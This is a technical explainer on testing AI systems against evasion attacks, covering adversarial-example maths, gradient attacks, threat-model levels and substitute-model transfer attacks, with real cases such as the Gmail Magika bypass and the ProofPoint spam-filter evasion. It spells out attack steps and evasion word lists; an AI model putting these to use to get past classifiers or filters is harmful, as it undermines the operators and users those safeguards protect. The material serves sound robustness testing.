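# Gray-box and black-box evasion attacks on AI systems, and how to test for them

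## What an evasion attack is and how its success is measured

In an evasion attack, someone makes a finished AI system give a wrong output by changing only its input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A spammer might reword a message until it gets past a filter, or a fraudster might wear a wig to get a fake driving licence through an automated face check. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report the wig as a real case in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST. According to federal prosecutors, it was part of a 2.5 million dollar unemployment fraud.

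Adversarial examples against spam filters date back to 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two teams independently worked out how to compute adversarial examples for neural networks instead of finding them by trial and error. Others then used physical objects in attacks, misleading face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road sign classifier with black and white stickers. Real attackers can use much cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by simply cropping, masking or blurring images.

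Evasion is closely related to some other attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model, usually before the system goes into use. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the answers to copy it. Prompt injection works through the input, as evasion does, but the attacker plants instructions in the text that a system processes so that the system follows them against its intended use.

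### The definition in symbols

A machine-learning model goes through training, when an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to fit example data, and then deployment, when the model processes new inputs. Evasion belongs to deployment. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, leave the parameters out of their notation altogether, because the model is fixed. Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the correct output. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that

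d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

Here d is a measure of the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that a test allows. The altered input must also remain valid. For example, a pixel cannot be brighter than white.

This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong output will do. In the targeted form, the attacker picks a particular wrong output t in advance, and the condition becomes f(x′) = t. An untargeted attack is enough for someone who wants a face recognition system to miss them, but passing as a named colleague takes a targeted one. The targeted form requires a larger change, though perhaps not much larger. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the difference was modest in image classification and shrank as the images got bigger.

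The condition f(x′) ≠ y is a valid test only if y is still the right answer after the change. This hardly matters for an accurate model and a tiny change. But heavy edits to a document may change the right answer, so a tester has to check the label of the altered document as well as that of the original.

The usual distances for images, as Carlini and Wagner set them out, are:

- L0, the number of pixels that differ, however much each one changes.
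- L2, the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It can stay small when many pixels change slightly.
- L∞, the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 in L∞ lets every colour value in an image move by up to 8 of the 255 steps of brightness.

None of these perfectly measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and earlier work used them.

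Official definitions differ on whether the change has to be small, even within one document. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard numbered prEN 18282, defines an "adversarial example" as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. It defines "model evasion" as an attack in which the attacker can "alter correct behaviour" of the system on specific inputs or classes of inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. The wig and the cropped phishing image are clearly model evasion, but whether they are also adversarial examples depends on what counts as small. A provider who tests only tiny pixel changes therefore leaves much of the wider definition untested. The wider definition seems safer for planning tests, and it includes the formula above as the special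 case where someone has fixed a distance and a budget.

### Why small changes can be enough

A toy spam filter shows the mechanism. It has three input features, which it multiplies by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and adds up, together with a constant (the bias) of −0.3. If the score is positive, the filter blocks the message. For the input (1, 1, 1) the score is

0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1

and the filter blocks. The attacker now lowers the two features with positive weights by 0.11 and raises the feature with the negative weight by 0.11. The input becomes (0.89, 1.11, 0.89), and the score becomes

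0.445 − 0.333 + 0.178 − 0.3 = −0.01

so the message gets through. In L∞ the change measures 0.11, in L2 about 0.19, and in L0 it is 3, since all three features moved. An attacker who could touch only one feature would have to move the first by more than 0.2.

The direction of the changes matters more than their size here. There are eight ways to move three features up or down by 0.11 each, and exactly one of them flips the decision. Raising all three, for instance, increases the score to 0.144. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attacker, because the effects of its separate changes largely cancel, while an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up.

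Changing each feature by at most ε can shift a linear model's score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write this as εmn, for n features with average absolute weight m. In the toy filter the absolute weights sum to 1, so the attacker needs an ε just above 0.1. If the filter had 3,000 features with the same average absolute weight and the same score of 0.1, an ε just above 0.0001 would be enough.

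That calculation overstates the attacker's advantage, because weights in real networks shrink as the number of inputs grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects for this. Typical weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, so vulnerability grows with that square root rather than in proportion to the number of inputs. The needed change is still tiny. If the toy filter were scaled up by this rule to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, it would flip at a change of about 0.00045 per value, roughly a ninth of one brightness step.

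Experiments also suggest that higher-resolution images need less change per pixel to be misclassified. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prepared the same photographs at several resolutions, trained separate networks for each, and measured the mean squared change needed to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels cut this measure by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another, even for the most robust model at each size. Since the measure is a square, the typical change per pixel fell by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 4.5, compared with 6.25 under the square-root rule. The gap may come from the defences in those models, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong regularisation (a penalty in training that keeps a model's responses smooth) weakens the effect of input size.

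Researchers disagree about how far the linear explanation applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that a linear approximation closely predicts the damage in practice. Both findings can hold if the slope stays roughly the same across the bends. Testers don't need to settle the question, because the attack derived from the linear explanation works either way.

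### The gradient attack

In the toy filter the attacker reads the harmful direction off the weights. A deep network has no single list of weights that gives it, but it has a gradient. Take the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only its signs:

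x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss and θ the parameters. The attacker runs the input through the model, computes the gradient, and moves every value by ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. On a linear model with two classes this is the best possible attack within an L∞ budget, and on the toy filter it reproduces the change worked out above. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The error rate went from 1.6% to 99%, at an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a visible change, though people can still read the digits.

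Projected gradient descent is the stronger, iterative version. It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the input back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

Both methods require the model's parameters, which an outside attacker seldom has. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) therefore treats the full-knowledge attack as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability and as the benchmark for other attacks. Attackers without access have to approximate this attack, either by estimating the gradient from how the model's outputs respond to small changes in the input or by computing the gradient on a substitute model of their own.

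### Counting successes

Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs with known correct answers, and the system gets 920 of them right. The tester then attacks those 920 within a fixed budget, and the system gets 138 of them wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 920 / 1,000 | 92% |
| Attack success rate | 138 / 920 | 15% |
| Robust accuracy | (920 − 138) / 1,000 | 78.2% |

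The attack success rate is the share of initially correct outputs that the attack turns wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the system still handles correctly under attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give robust accuracy as clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. With a clean accuracy of 0.92 and an attack success rate of 0.15, robust accuracy is 0.92 × 0.85 = 0.782. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) rearranges the same formula to calculate the attack success rate.

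*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) instead divides by all inputs and counts every output that is wrong under attack, including those that were wrong to begin with. On the same test, this gives (80 + 138) / 1,000, or 21.8%. Both definitions are valid, but someone who sees 15% in one report and 21.8% in another might conclude that one system is safer when the results are identical. A test report should therefore state the denominator.

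It should also give clean accuracy next to the success rate, because a system that returns the same answer to everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Training a model to resist attacks usually lowers its clean accuracy somewhat. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers, taken from a public leaderboard with entries up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. By the formula above, that is an attack success rate of just under 20%. The best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy, 5.9 percentage points higher than the hardened one.

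These figures mean little without the budget. The toy filter withstands every attack at an L∞ budget of 0.09 and fails at 0.11, so a tester could report either 0% or 100% success on that input by choosing ε. Cinà and colleagues say that curves of robust accuracy against ε give a fuller picture. They also separate fixed-budget attacks, which try to cause errors within a given ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error on each input and so show directly how close that input is to failing.

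That is useful because, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, an average such as 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. The 138 failures above could be scattered across all kinds of input or include nearly every image of one particular road sign, and the table would look the same.

These figures depend on the strength of the attack. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to attack, had cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images. The networks had been just as vulnerable when the measured rate was 0.5%. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a stronger attack on the same inputs and within the same budget can lower it.

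Regulators ask for test evidence because there is little other evidence that a system is secure. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the formal security proofs that modern cryptography often has, and that many defences are used only because they seem to work. The EU's AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and the CEN-CENELEC draft written to support them has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria.

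## What separates black-box, gray-box and white-box attackers

Attackers differ a lot in what they know about a system, so researchers usually sort them into three levels. Vassilev and colleagues define the levels like this:

- A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, its architecture (how the model's layers are arranged and connected) and its hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose for training).
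- A black-box attacker knows next to nothing about the system. Such an attacker may be able to query the model, meaning submit inputs and see the outputs, but has no other information about how the developers trained it.
- A gray-box attacker is anyone in between.

In the toy spam filter, a white-box attacker knows the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. A gray-box attacker might know which three features the filter uses and that it adds them up, but not the weights. A black-box attacker sends messages and sees which ones get through.

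Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly as a worst case. White-box attackers also know about any defences the system has. An attacker needs this knowledge for an adaptive attack, which is designed against those particular defences.

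Gray-box, the middle level, covers a wide range of attackers. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who has the parameters but not the training data. These two have very different capabilities for evasion. The formula for the fast gradient sign method uses the parameters, the input and the correct output, but no training data, so an attacker with the parameters can run the gradient attack at full strength. An attacker with only the architecture has to approximate it. The label "gray-box" alone in a test report could mean either attacker.

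### Knowledge and capability

Vassilev and colleagues list what an attacker can do separately from what the attacker knows. They name six capabilities: control of the training data, its labels, the model, the source code and the inputs to the finished system, plus query access. Evasion always requires control of the inputs and often uses query access. The other four capabilities are used mainly for poisoning.

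It is tempting to treat query access as a kind of knowledge, but an attacker can have either without the other. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, give two examples of attackers who know little and have opposite kinds of access. Someone writing malware to get past a particular victim's scanner may have no way to query that scanner beforehand. Someone who has a model on their own hardware, encrypted in a secure enclave (a protected part of the processor that keeps the parameters unreadable), can query it as often as they like. Adding two attackers who know a lot gives four combinations:

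| | No query access | Query access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows little | Malware author facing a victim's unknown scanner | Owner of a device with an encrypted model |
| Knows a lot | Former employee without an account | Customer of a service that runs a public model unchanged |

Protective measures also restrict either what an attacker knows about the system or how much they can query it. Keeping the architecture secret does the first and a rate limit does the second, so neither can replace the other. If a test plan doesn't separate knowledge from query access, nobody can tell which of these measures the result depends on.

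Vassilev and colleagues point out that read access to the training data, source code or parameters may be crucial for the stronger white-box attacks, even if the attacker cannot modify any of them.

In practice, access seems to be more all-or-nothing than the theory suggests. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked who could access their models and data. Organisations generally either let people query the model and see its outputs, or gave them no access. The researchers also considered employees and clients separately from third parties. It makes sense for testers to do the same, because a system can be open to one group and closed to the other.

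### The four parts of FAIL

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, split the gray area into four parts, whose initials give the framework its name. Each part comes with questions that a tester can put to a system's developers:

- **Features.** Which input features does the attacker know about, and can the attacker get their exact values?
- **Algorithm.** Does the attacker know the type of model, the training method or the parameters?
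- **Instances.** Does the attacker have all of the training examples, some of them, or at least enough similar ones to train a good model?
- **Leverage.** Which features can the attacker change, and what side effects do the changes have?

Leverage is a capability, while the other entries are kinds of knowledge. Features and leverage need separate entries because an attacker may know about a feature without being able to change it. For example, a malware detector might look at a program's system calls and its reputation score. A malware author can rewrite the system calls but might have no way to raise the reputation score, despite knowing all about it. Suciu and colleagues note that attackers can also sometimes change a secret feature indirectly without knowing that it exists.

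The framework also shows how loosely researchers use "black-box". Suciu and colleagues compare two earlier papers that both call their attacker black-box, although one attacker knows the full set of features and the other has only the raw data from which the system computes them.

Suciu and colleagues then measured how much each part matters for one evasion attack. The target was a small neural network that read handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy, and the attacker wanted it to output a particular wrong digit. In each setting, the attacker built their own model with whatever knowledge they had and used it to make 100 adversarial examples. Suciu and colleagues then counted how many also worked on the target.

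| Limit on the attacker | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (full knowledge) | 80% | 80% |
| Could not see the outer pixels (two settings) | 67% and 86% | 3% and 7% |
| Own model had one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Own model had half the neurons in its fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| Had only 70% of the training data | 93% | 18% |
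| Could change only 18% of the pixels | 80% | 4% |
| Could change only 41% of the pixels | 80% | 34% |
| Could change only 62% of the pixels | 80% | 80% |

Every gap in the attackers' knowledge greatly reduced their success, and hidden features reduced it most. The attackers would not have noticed, because their attacks still succeeded at least 67% of the time on their own models. But an attacker who could alter only 62% of the image did as well as one who could alter all of it, so restricting what attackers can change (their leverage) may achieve nothing until the restriction is severe.

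These results come from one attack on one small network. Earlier work reported success rates above 80% for attackers with limited knowledge. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the earlier attackers assembled their training data, which made their model a closer copy of the target. So the ranking of the four parts may well differ for another system, and the low figures are poor evidence that keeping a feature secret would stop an attacker with a better method.

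### Queries, outputs and the attacker's own data

FAIL has no separate part for queries. Suciu and colleagues treat the number of queries as a budget constraint, alongside other limits on the attacker's resources. Suya and colleagues put queries at the centre instead, and describe black-box attackers along four dimensions:

- **Query access**: whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final adversarial input.
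- **Output detail**: whether the system returns only a label, confidence scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for every class.
- **Quality of the attacker's data**: whether it overlaps completely, partly or not at all with the kind of data used to train the target.
- **Quantity of the attacker's data**: whether there is enough to train a useful model.

Attackers also differ in whether they can get a model that someone else has already trained. An attacker who downloads a model trained on data like the target's gets much of the benefit of that data without having any of it.

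The dimensions interact because an attacker can use queries to gain knowledge. Suppose the toy filter returned its score, and the attacker knew only that it was linear with three features. The filter returns −0.3 for the input (0, 0, 0), which is the bias. It returns 0.2 for (1, 0, 0), so the first weight must be 0.5. Two more queries give the other weights, so after four queries the gray-box attacker knows all the filter's parameters, as a white-box attacker would.

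Extracting a deep network takes far more queries. Suya and colleagues mention a method that uses at least 4 million for models trained on CIFAR-10. But the attacker only has to extract the model once and can use the copy for every later attack. The copy also doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it has similar weak points, which Suya and colleagues expect to be an easier goal.

A label such as "black-box" describes an attacker at the start of an attack. How long the label stays accurate depends on the query budget, which is the number of inputs the attacker may submit.

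### What published evaluations leave out

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 published attacks into a 24-cell grid of these dimensions, and half the cells are empty. No attack in the survey was designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although this is probably the most common situation, since anyone can collect roughly similar images from the internet. Only one attack was designed specifically for interfaces that return scores for the few most likely classes, as most real prediction services do. The survey goes up to 2023, so later work may have filled some of the gaps.

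They tried to address that last gap by adapting an existing attack, with a limit of 100,000 queries and a system that returned the score of its top class. The adapted attack clearly beat the earlier one, but an attack that used only the label mostly did better than both. Extra information can't make the best possible attack weaker, so this result must come from immature methods. Testers of such a system should therefore run label-only attacks as well, even though an attacker can also see the score.

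The survey also found unfair comparisons. One paper introduced an attack that used four substitute models (models the attacker owns and uses in place of the target) and compared it with an older attack that used none. The new attack needed 1,242 queries on average and the old one 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave the old attack the same four models in the simplest way they could think of. They made adversarial examples on the substitutes, tried them on the target, and ran the old attack only where those examples failed. This combination needed 117 queries on average and succeeded every time, while the new attack succeeded 97.7% of the time.

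Another problem is that papers often stop attacks too early, after a fixed number of steps, usually 10 if the attacker will accept any wrong output. A real attacker has no reason to stop there. In one test, when Suya and colleagues let an attack run longer, its success rate rose from less than 20% to nearly 80%. Testers can't use success on the substitute models to decide when to stop, because attacks fooled the substitutes almost at once while their success on the target kept rising. Suya and colleagues recommend giving attacks equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps, and continuing until the success rate levels off.

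They also criticise researchers for testing in easy settings, such as untargeted attacks on undefended models, where nearly every attack succeeds and the differences between attacks disappear.

Mistakes like these mostly make attacks look weaker than they are, so a tester who repeated them would overestimate the system's safety. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence covers only image classifiers, and they see little evidence that the rankings carry over to areas such as malware detection. Still, the advice to use everything the assumed attacker has, and to keep going until the attack stops improving, seems sound for any system.

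### Hard cases

Some common attackers do not obviously fit any of the three levels. Testers can classify them by what an attacker could obtain with realistic effort, which may be much more than the developer has published.

Many developers build products by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which means training it further on their own data. Anyone can download the original model, so the attacker knows the architecture and the starting parameters but not the final ones. This is gray-box access, and it is often close to white-box because the attacker can use the downloaded model as a substitute for the fine-tuned one. The less the developer changed, the closer it is. If they kept the original layers fixed and trained only a new final layer, nearly all of the model is public.

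If a developer deploys a public model unchanged, the attacker has white-box knowledge of that component. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Gmail, whose malware detection used a model called Magika to identify each file's type and route it to a suitable scanner. Google had published Magika as open source. The researchers guessed that Gmail ran the public version, confirmed it by sending a few samples and comparing the behaviour, and could then compute attacks on their own copy. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and they showed that files altered this way could get past the whole pipeline. An outsider repeating this attack would have full knowledge of Magika but very little of the scanners behind it. The attack is therefore gray-box on the system and white-box on Magika,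 so a test report should give the attacker's level of knowledge for each component.

**A leaked feature list** turns a black-box attacker into a gray-box one, possibly a strong one. According to Suciu and colleagues, security companies often protect their detectors more by keeping some features secret than by hiding the type of model. In the digit experiment, not knowing the features also hurt the attacker most. A leak could undo much of that protection, though it would not give the attacker the parameters or the power to change the features.

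**An interface that returns explanations** doesn't fit any of the three levels of output detail. Suppose the toy filter reported how much each feature contributed to the score (weight times value). For the input (1, 1, 1) it would return 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, which are the weights, so an attacker could learn them with one query instead of four. In a deep network, the contributions describe the model's behaviour only around that one input, so they don't reveal the whole model. But if the developers calculate them from the gradient, the contributions may reveal the direction that a black-box attacker would otherwise need many queries to estimate. This attacker starts as black-box with unusually detailed output, and a test that doesn't use the explanations will underestimate the attacker.

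A former employee may have gray-box knowledge of the architecture, the features and much of the training data, but no more access than any customer. If they kept a copy of the parameters, they are a white-box attacker until the company replaces the model. Even then, the old model is probably an excellent substitute for the new one, since the company is likely to have trained both on much the same data with much the same code.

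An attacker who can read a model from a device's memory has white-box access, even if the manufacturer treats the model as confidential. If every unit contains the same model, one buyer's copy can be used to prepare attacks on all of them. If a secure enclave keeps the parameters from being read, the same buyer is a black-box attacker with unlimited queries. The level of access therefore depends on how well the hardware protection works, which needs a separate test.

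### Other uses of the same words

*Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report by the European standards body ETSI, sorts attack techniques into only two categories, those that require full knowledge and those that require zero knowledge. It puts attacks built on a substitute model under zero knowledge, although an attacker who trains the substitute on the target's real training data would be gray-box by the NIST definition. The two categories work well enough for techniques, since a technique either needs the model's internals or it doesn't, but a tester who used only these categories to describe attackers could easily overlook those with partial knowledge. The report also covers only the machine-learning component, not its integration with the rest of the system, so it would not by itself lead a tester to the Gmail problem.

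In software testing, "black-box" describes the tester's method, which is to derive tests from what a program should do without looking at its code. In evasion testing, the term describes the attacker the tester imitates, so an assessor who has the model's parameters can still imitate a black-box attacker by not using them.

In explainability research, a black box is a model whose reasoning people cannot follow. An attacker can still have full access to such a model. In the slide deck *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) prints the raw parameters of a tiny network and remarks that by themselves they reveal nothing about how the model behaves. An attacker can still put those numbers into a program and compute the gradient without understanding them.

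### Should secrecy count as protection?

Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to evasion, it implies that a test should give a system no credit for things that attackers merely happen not to know.

There are three good reasons to accept this. First, secrets get out through leaks, departing staff, devices that contain the model and the model's responses to queries. Second, hiding a weakness doesn't fix it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that seemed to work because standard attacks could no longer find a useful gradient. Using attacks designed to get around this, it circumvented seven of the nine defences it studied, all accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Third, a company that loses a cryptographic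 key can generate another in seconds, but a company whose model is exposed has to train a new one, which may share the old one's weaknesses.

The principle does allow a key, but it is hard to decide what may serve as one. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defender may keep a relatively small set of secrets, as is normal elsewhere in computer security. Under that assumption, they developed a defended version of Magika, which Gmail now uses. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time, whereas changing 13 bytes had worked 90% of the time before the defense. Attackers can still query the deployed system or prepare their files on another model, so the secret makes evasion harder but not impossible.

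Other researchers object to testing against an all-knowing attacker. Suciu and colleagues warn that overestimating attackers gives an inaccurate picture of the threat. Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that research is often too generous to attackers, and that black-box evasion papers assume impractical numbers of queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot access such a system's gradients and are not meant to query it, and its features depend on each other in ways that limit what an attacker can change. The paper cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

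That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a successful evasion looks like ordinary traffic and may leave little evidence. The point also supports the paper's own argument against costly defences. Grosse and colleagues are more cautious. They asked mainly about public access and say that real systems may be more exposed than the answers they received suggest. They also conclude that all six kinds of attack they studied, including evasion, are relevant in practice, since some versions work with few queries. Nasr and colleagues agree that attackers rarely compute gradients, because there is usually an easier way to reach their goal, but they present Gmail as a case where the gradient attack was easier.

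Both sides have a point, partly because they want to know different things. A white-box test estimates how badly the system would perform if its secrets leaked, and a test with a likely attacker estimates how it performs while they stay secret. It seems best to run and report both, because the difference between the results shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. In the digit experiment, the difference was between a success rate of 80% and one of 3% to 7%. Providers who want credit for protection that depends on secrecy should have to name the secret, show how they guard it, and say how quickly they could replace it.

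## Attacks built on a substitute model

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can compute gradients on a substitute model instead. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another. The attack has three steps:

1. Download or train a substitute that does roughly the same job as the target.
2. Make adversarial examples on the substitute with a gradient method, such as projected gradient descent.
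3. Submit them to the target.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the substitute, the target and the data. A low transfer rate in a test may therefore mean that the target is robust, or only that the tester picked a bad substitute.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

The toy spam filter has the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the attacker's substitute has the weights 0.1, −0.9 and 0.4. The substitute is a poor copy, but all three signs are right, and the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs. The attacker therefore lowers the first and third features and raises the second, as someone with full knowledge of the filter would, and the message gets through at an ε just above 0.1.

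If the substitute has the wrong sign for the third weight, the attacker raises that feature instead of lowering it. The filter's score then falls by (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2)ε = 0.6ε instead of ε, so the attacker needs an ε of about 0.17. If only the first sign is wrong, the three effects cancel out and the attack fails however large ε is.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a general version of this. For an L2 budget, and a loss that is roughly linear near the input, a transferred attack raises the target's loss by

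Δℓ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos θ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and θ is the angle between that gradient and the substitute's. For a white-box attacker θ is 0, so the cosine is 1 and the attack has its full effect.

The size of the target's gradient doesn't depend on the substitute, so some targets are more vulnerable whichever substitute the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues found that, among models of the same type, those with stronger regularisation had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. The cosine between the two models' gradients depends on both models, and across many pairs it correlated with how much of the white-box attack's effect remained after transfer.

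A third factor is the stability of the substitute. If retraining it on another sample of similar data would change its loss greatly, an attack on it probably exploits a quirk that the target doesn't share. Simpler models are more stable, so they tend to make better substitutes. Demontis and colleagues tested this on models that told handwritten 8s from 9s, ranging from linear classifiers to small neural networks. They trained targets and substitutes on separate sets of 5,900 images and never queried the targets. The simpler substitutes did better on average, and substitutes trained on only 20% of the data did almost as well as those trained on all of it. Tests on Android malware detectors gave similar results. However, examples made on simple substitutes need larger changes.

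Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradients, but small changes computed on other models still fooled them on the digit task. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests resisted much better on the malware task, where the attacker could add at most 30 features to each program and so was unlikely to affect every tree. The same type of model can look weak or strong depending on which changes a test allows.

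Adversarial examples that barely fool the substitute model transfer poorly to the target. Demontis and colleagues therefore used the whole perturbation budget to make the substitute as confidently wrong as possible. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that fools the substitute, so they are a poor choice for a transfer test.

### Training a substitute from the target's answers

An attacker without labelled data can use the target's own answers as labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this with fairly few queries, even if the target returns only a label. They first tried querying random noise, but the substitutes didn't learn from it. The method that worked goes like this:

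1. Collect a small set of realistic inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for their labels and train a substitute on the results.
3. From each input x, make a new input x + λ · sign(J). Here λ is a step size, and J is the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x.
4. Query the target for the labels of the new inputs, retrain the substitute on everything, and repeat.

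The third step queries the target where the substitute's answer changes fastest, because information about the target's boundaries is most useful there. Each round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds.

The first commercial target was MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits and got access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its architecture or parameters. They then attacked it as outsiders. A substitute that started from 150 standard test images was only 81.20% accurate, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with that substitute. For a second substitute, the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad. It was only 67.00% accurate, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples still worked. So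 a substitute can be much less accurate than its target and still be good enough for an attack.

They repeated the attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression (a simple linear model) as the substitute. The figures are the shares of adversarial examples that the targets misclassified:

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
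| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined method) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

With 800 queries, the simpler substitute, a logistic regression model, did better against both services. Amazon's documentation revealed that its target was also a logistic regression model, which explains the result there. But the substitute doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples also transfer between different techniques, including neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

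These percentages are easy to overread. The researchers trained all three targets themselves, on a simple digit dataset. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for customers' own data and was separate from Cloud Vision, the ready-made image recognition product that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The changes were also visible, with an ε of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages include digits that the targets misclassified before the attack, although correcting for this lowers the 800-query results for logistic regression by less than one percentage point.

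In 2019, security researchers used a substitute model against the email filter of the security company ProofPoint. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter scored every word of an email and labelled the email as spam if the overall score was too low. It also wrote scores into email headers, where recipients could read them. The researchers collected these scores and used them to train their own copy of the filter. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the case record, reports that they learned from the copy to include words such as "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" and to avoid words such as "software", "99" and "unsub". They then wrote malicious emails that got past the real filter.

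The ProofPoint attackers didn't need to compute a new gradient for each email, because a list of good and bad words works for any message. They also had access to scores, which contain more information than the labels Papernot and colleagues limited themselves to. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634, as it would an ordinary software vulnerability.

### What partial knowledge adds

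Knowing the target's architecture helps, though the broad type of model seems to matter more than the details. Papernot and colleagues tried nine substitute architectures against their own digit classifier. At an ε of 0.4, the substitute with the target's exact architecture had a transfer rate of 75.74%, and the others ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%. The biggest loss came from leaving out convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images. They conclude that the choice of architecture has a limited impact. That seems to slightly understate a gap of up to 32 percentage points, but any attacker would know to use convolutional layers for images.

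The exact training data seems less valuable to an attacker than one might expect. Similar data was enough for Demontis and colleagues, and 100 handmade digits were nearly enough for Papernot and colleagues. Missing training data hurt the attacker in Suciu and colleagues' digit experiment, but that attack was targeted, which probably explains part of the difference.

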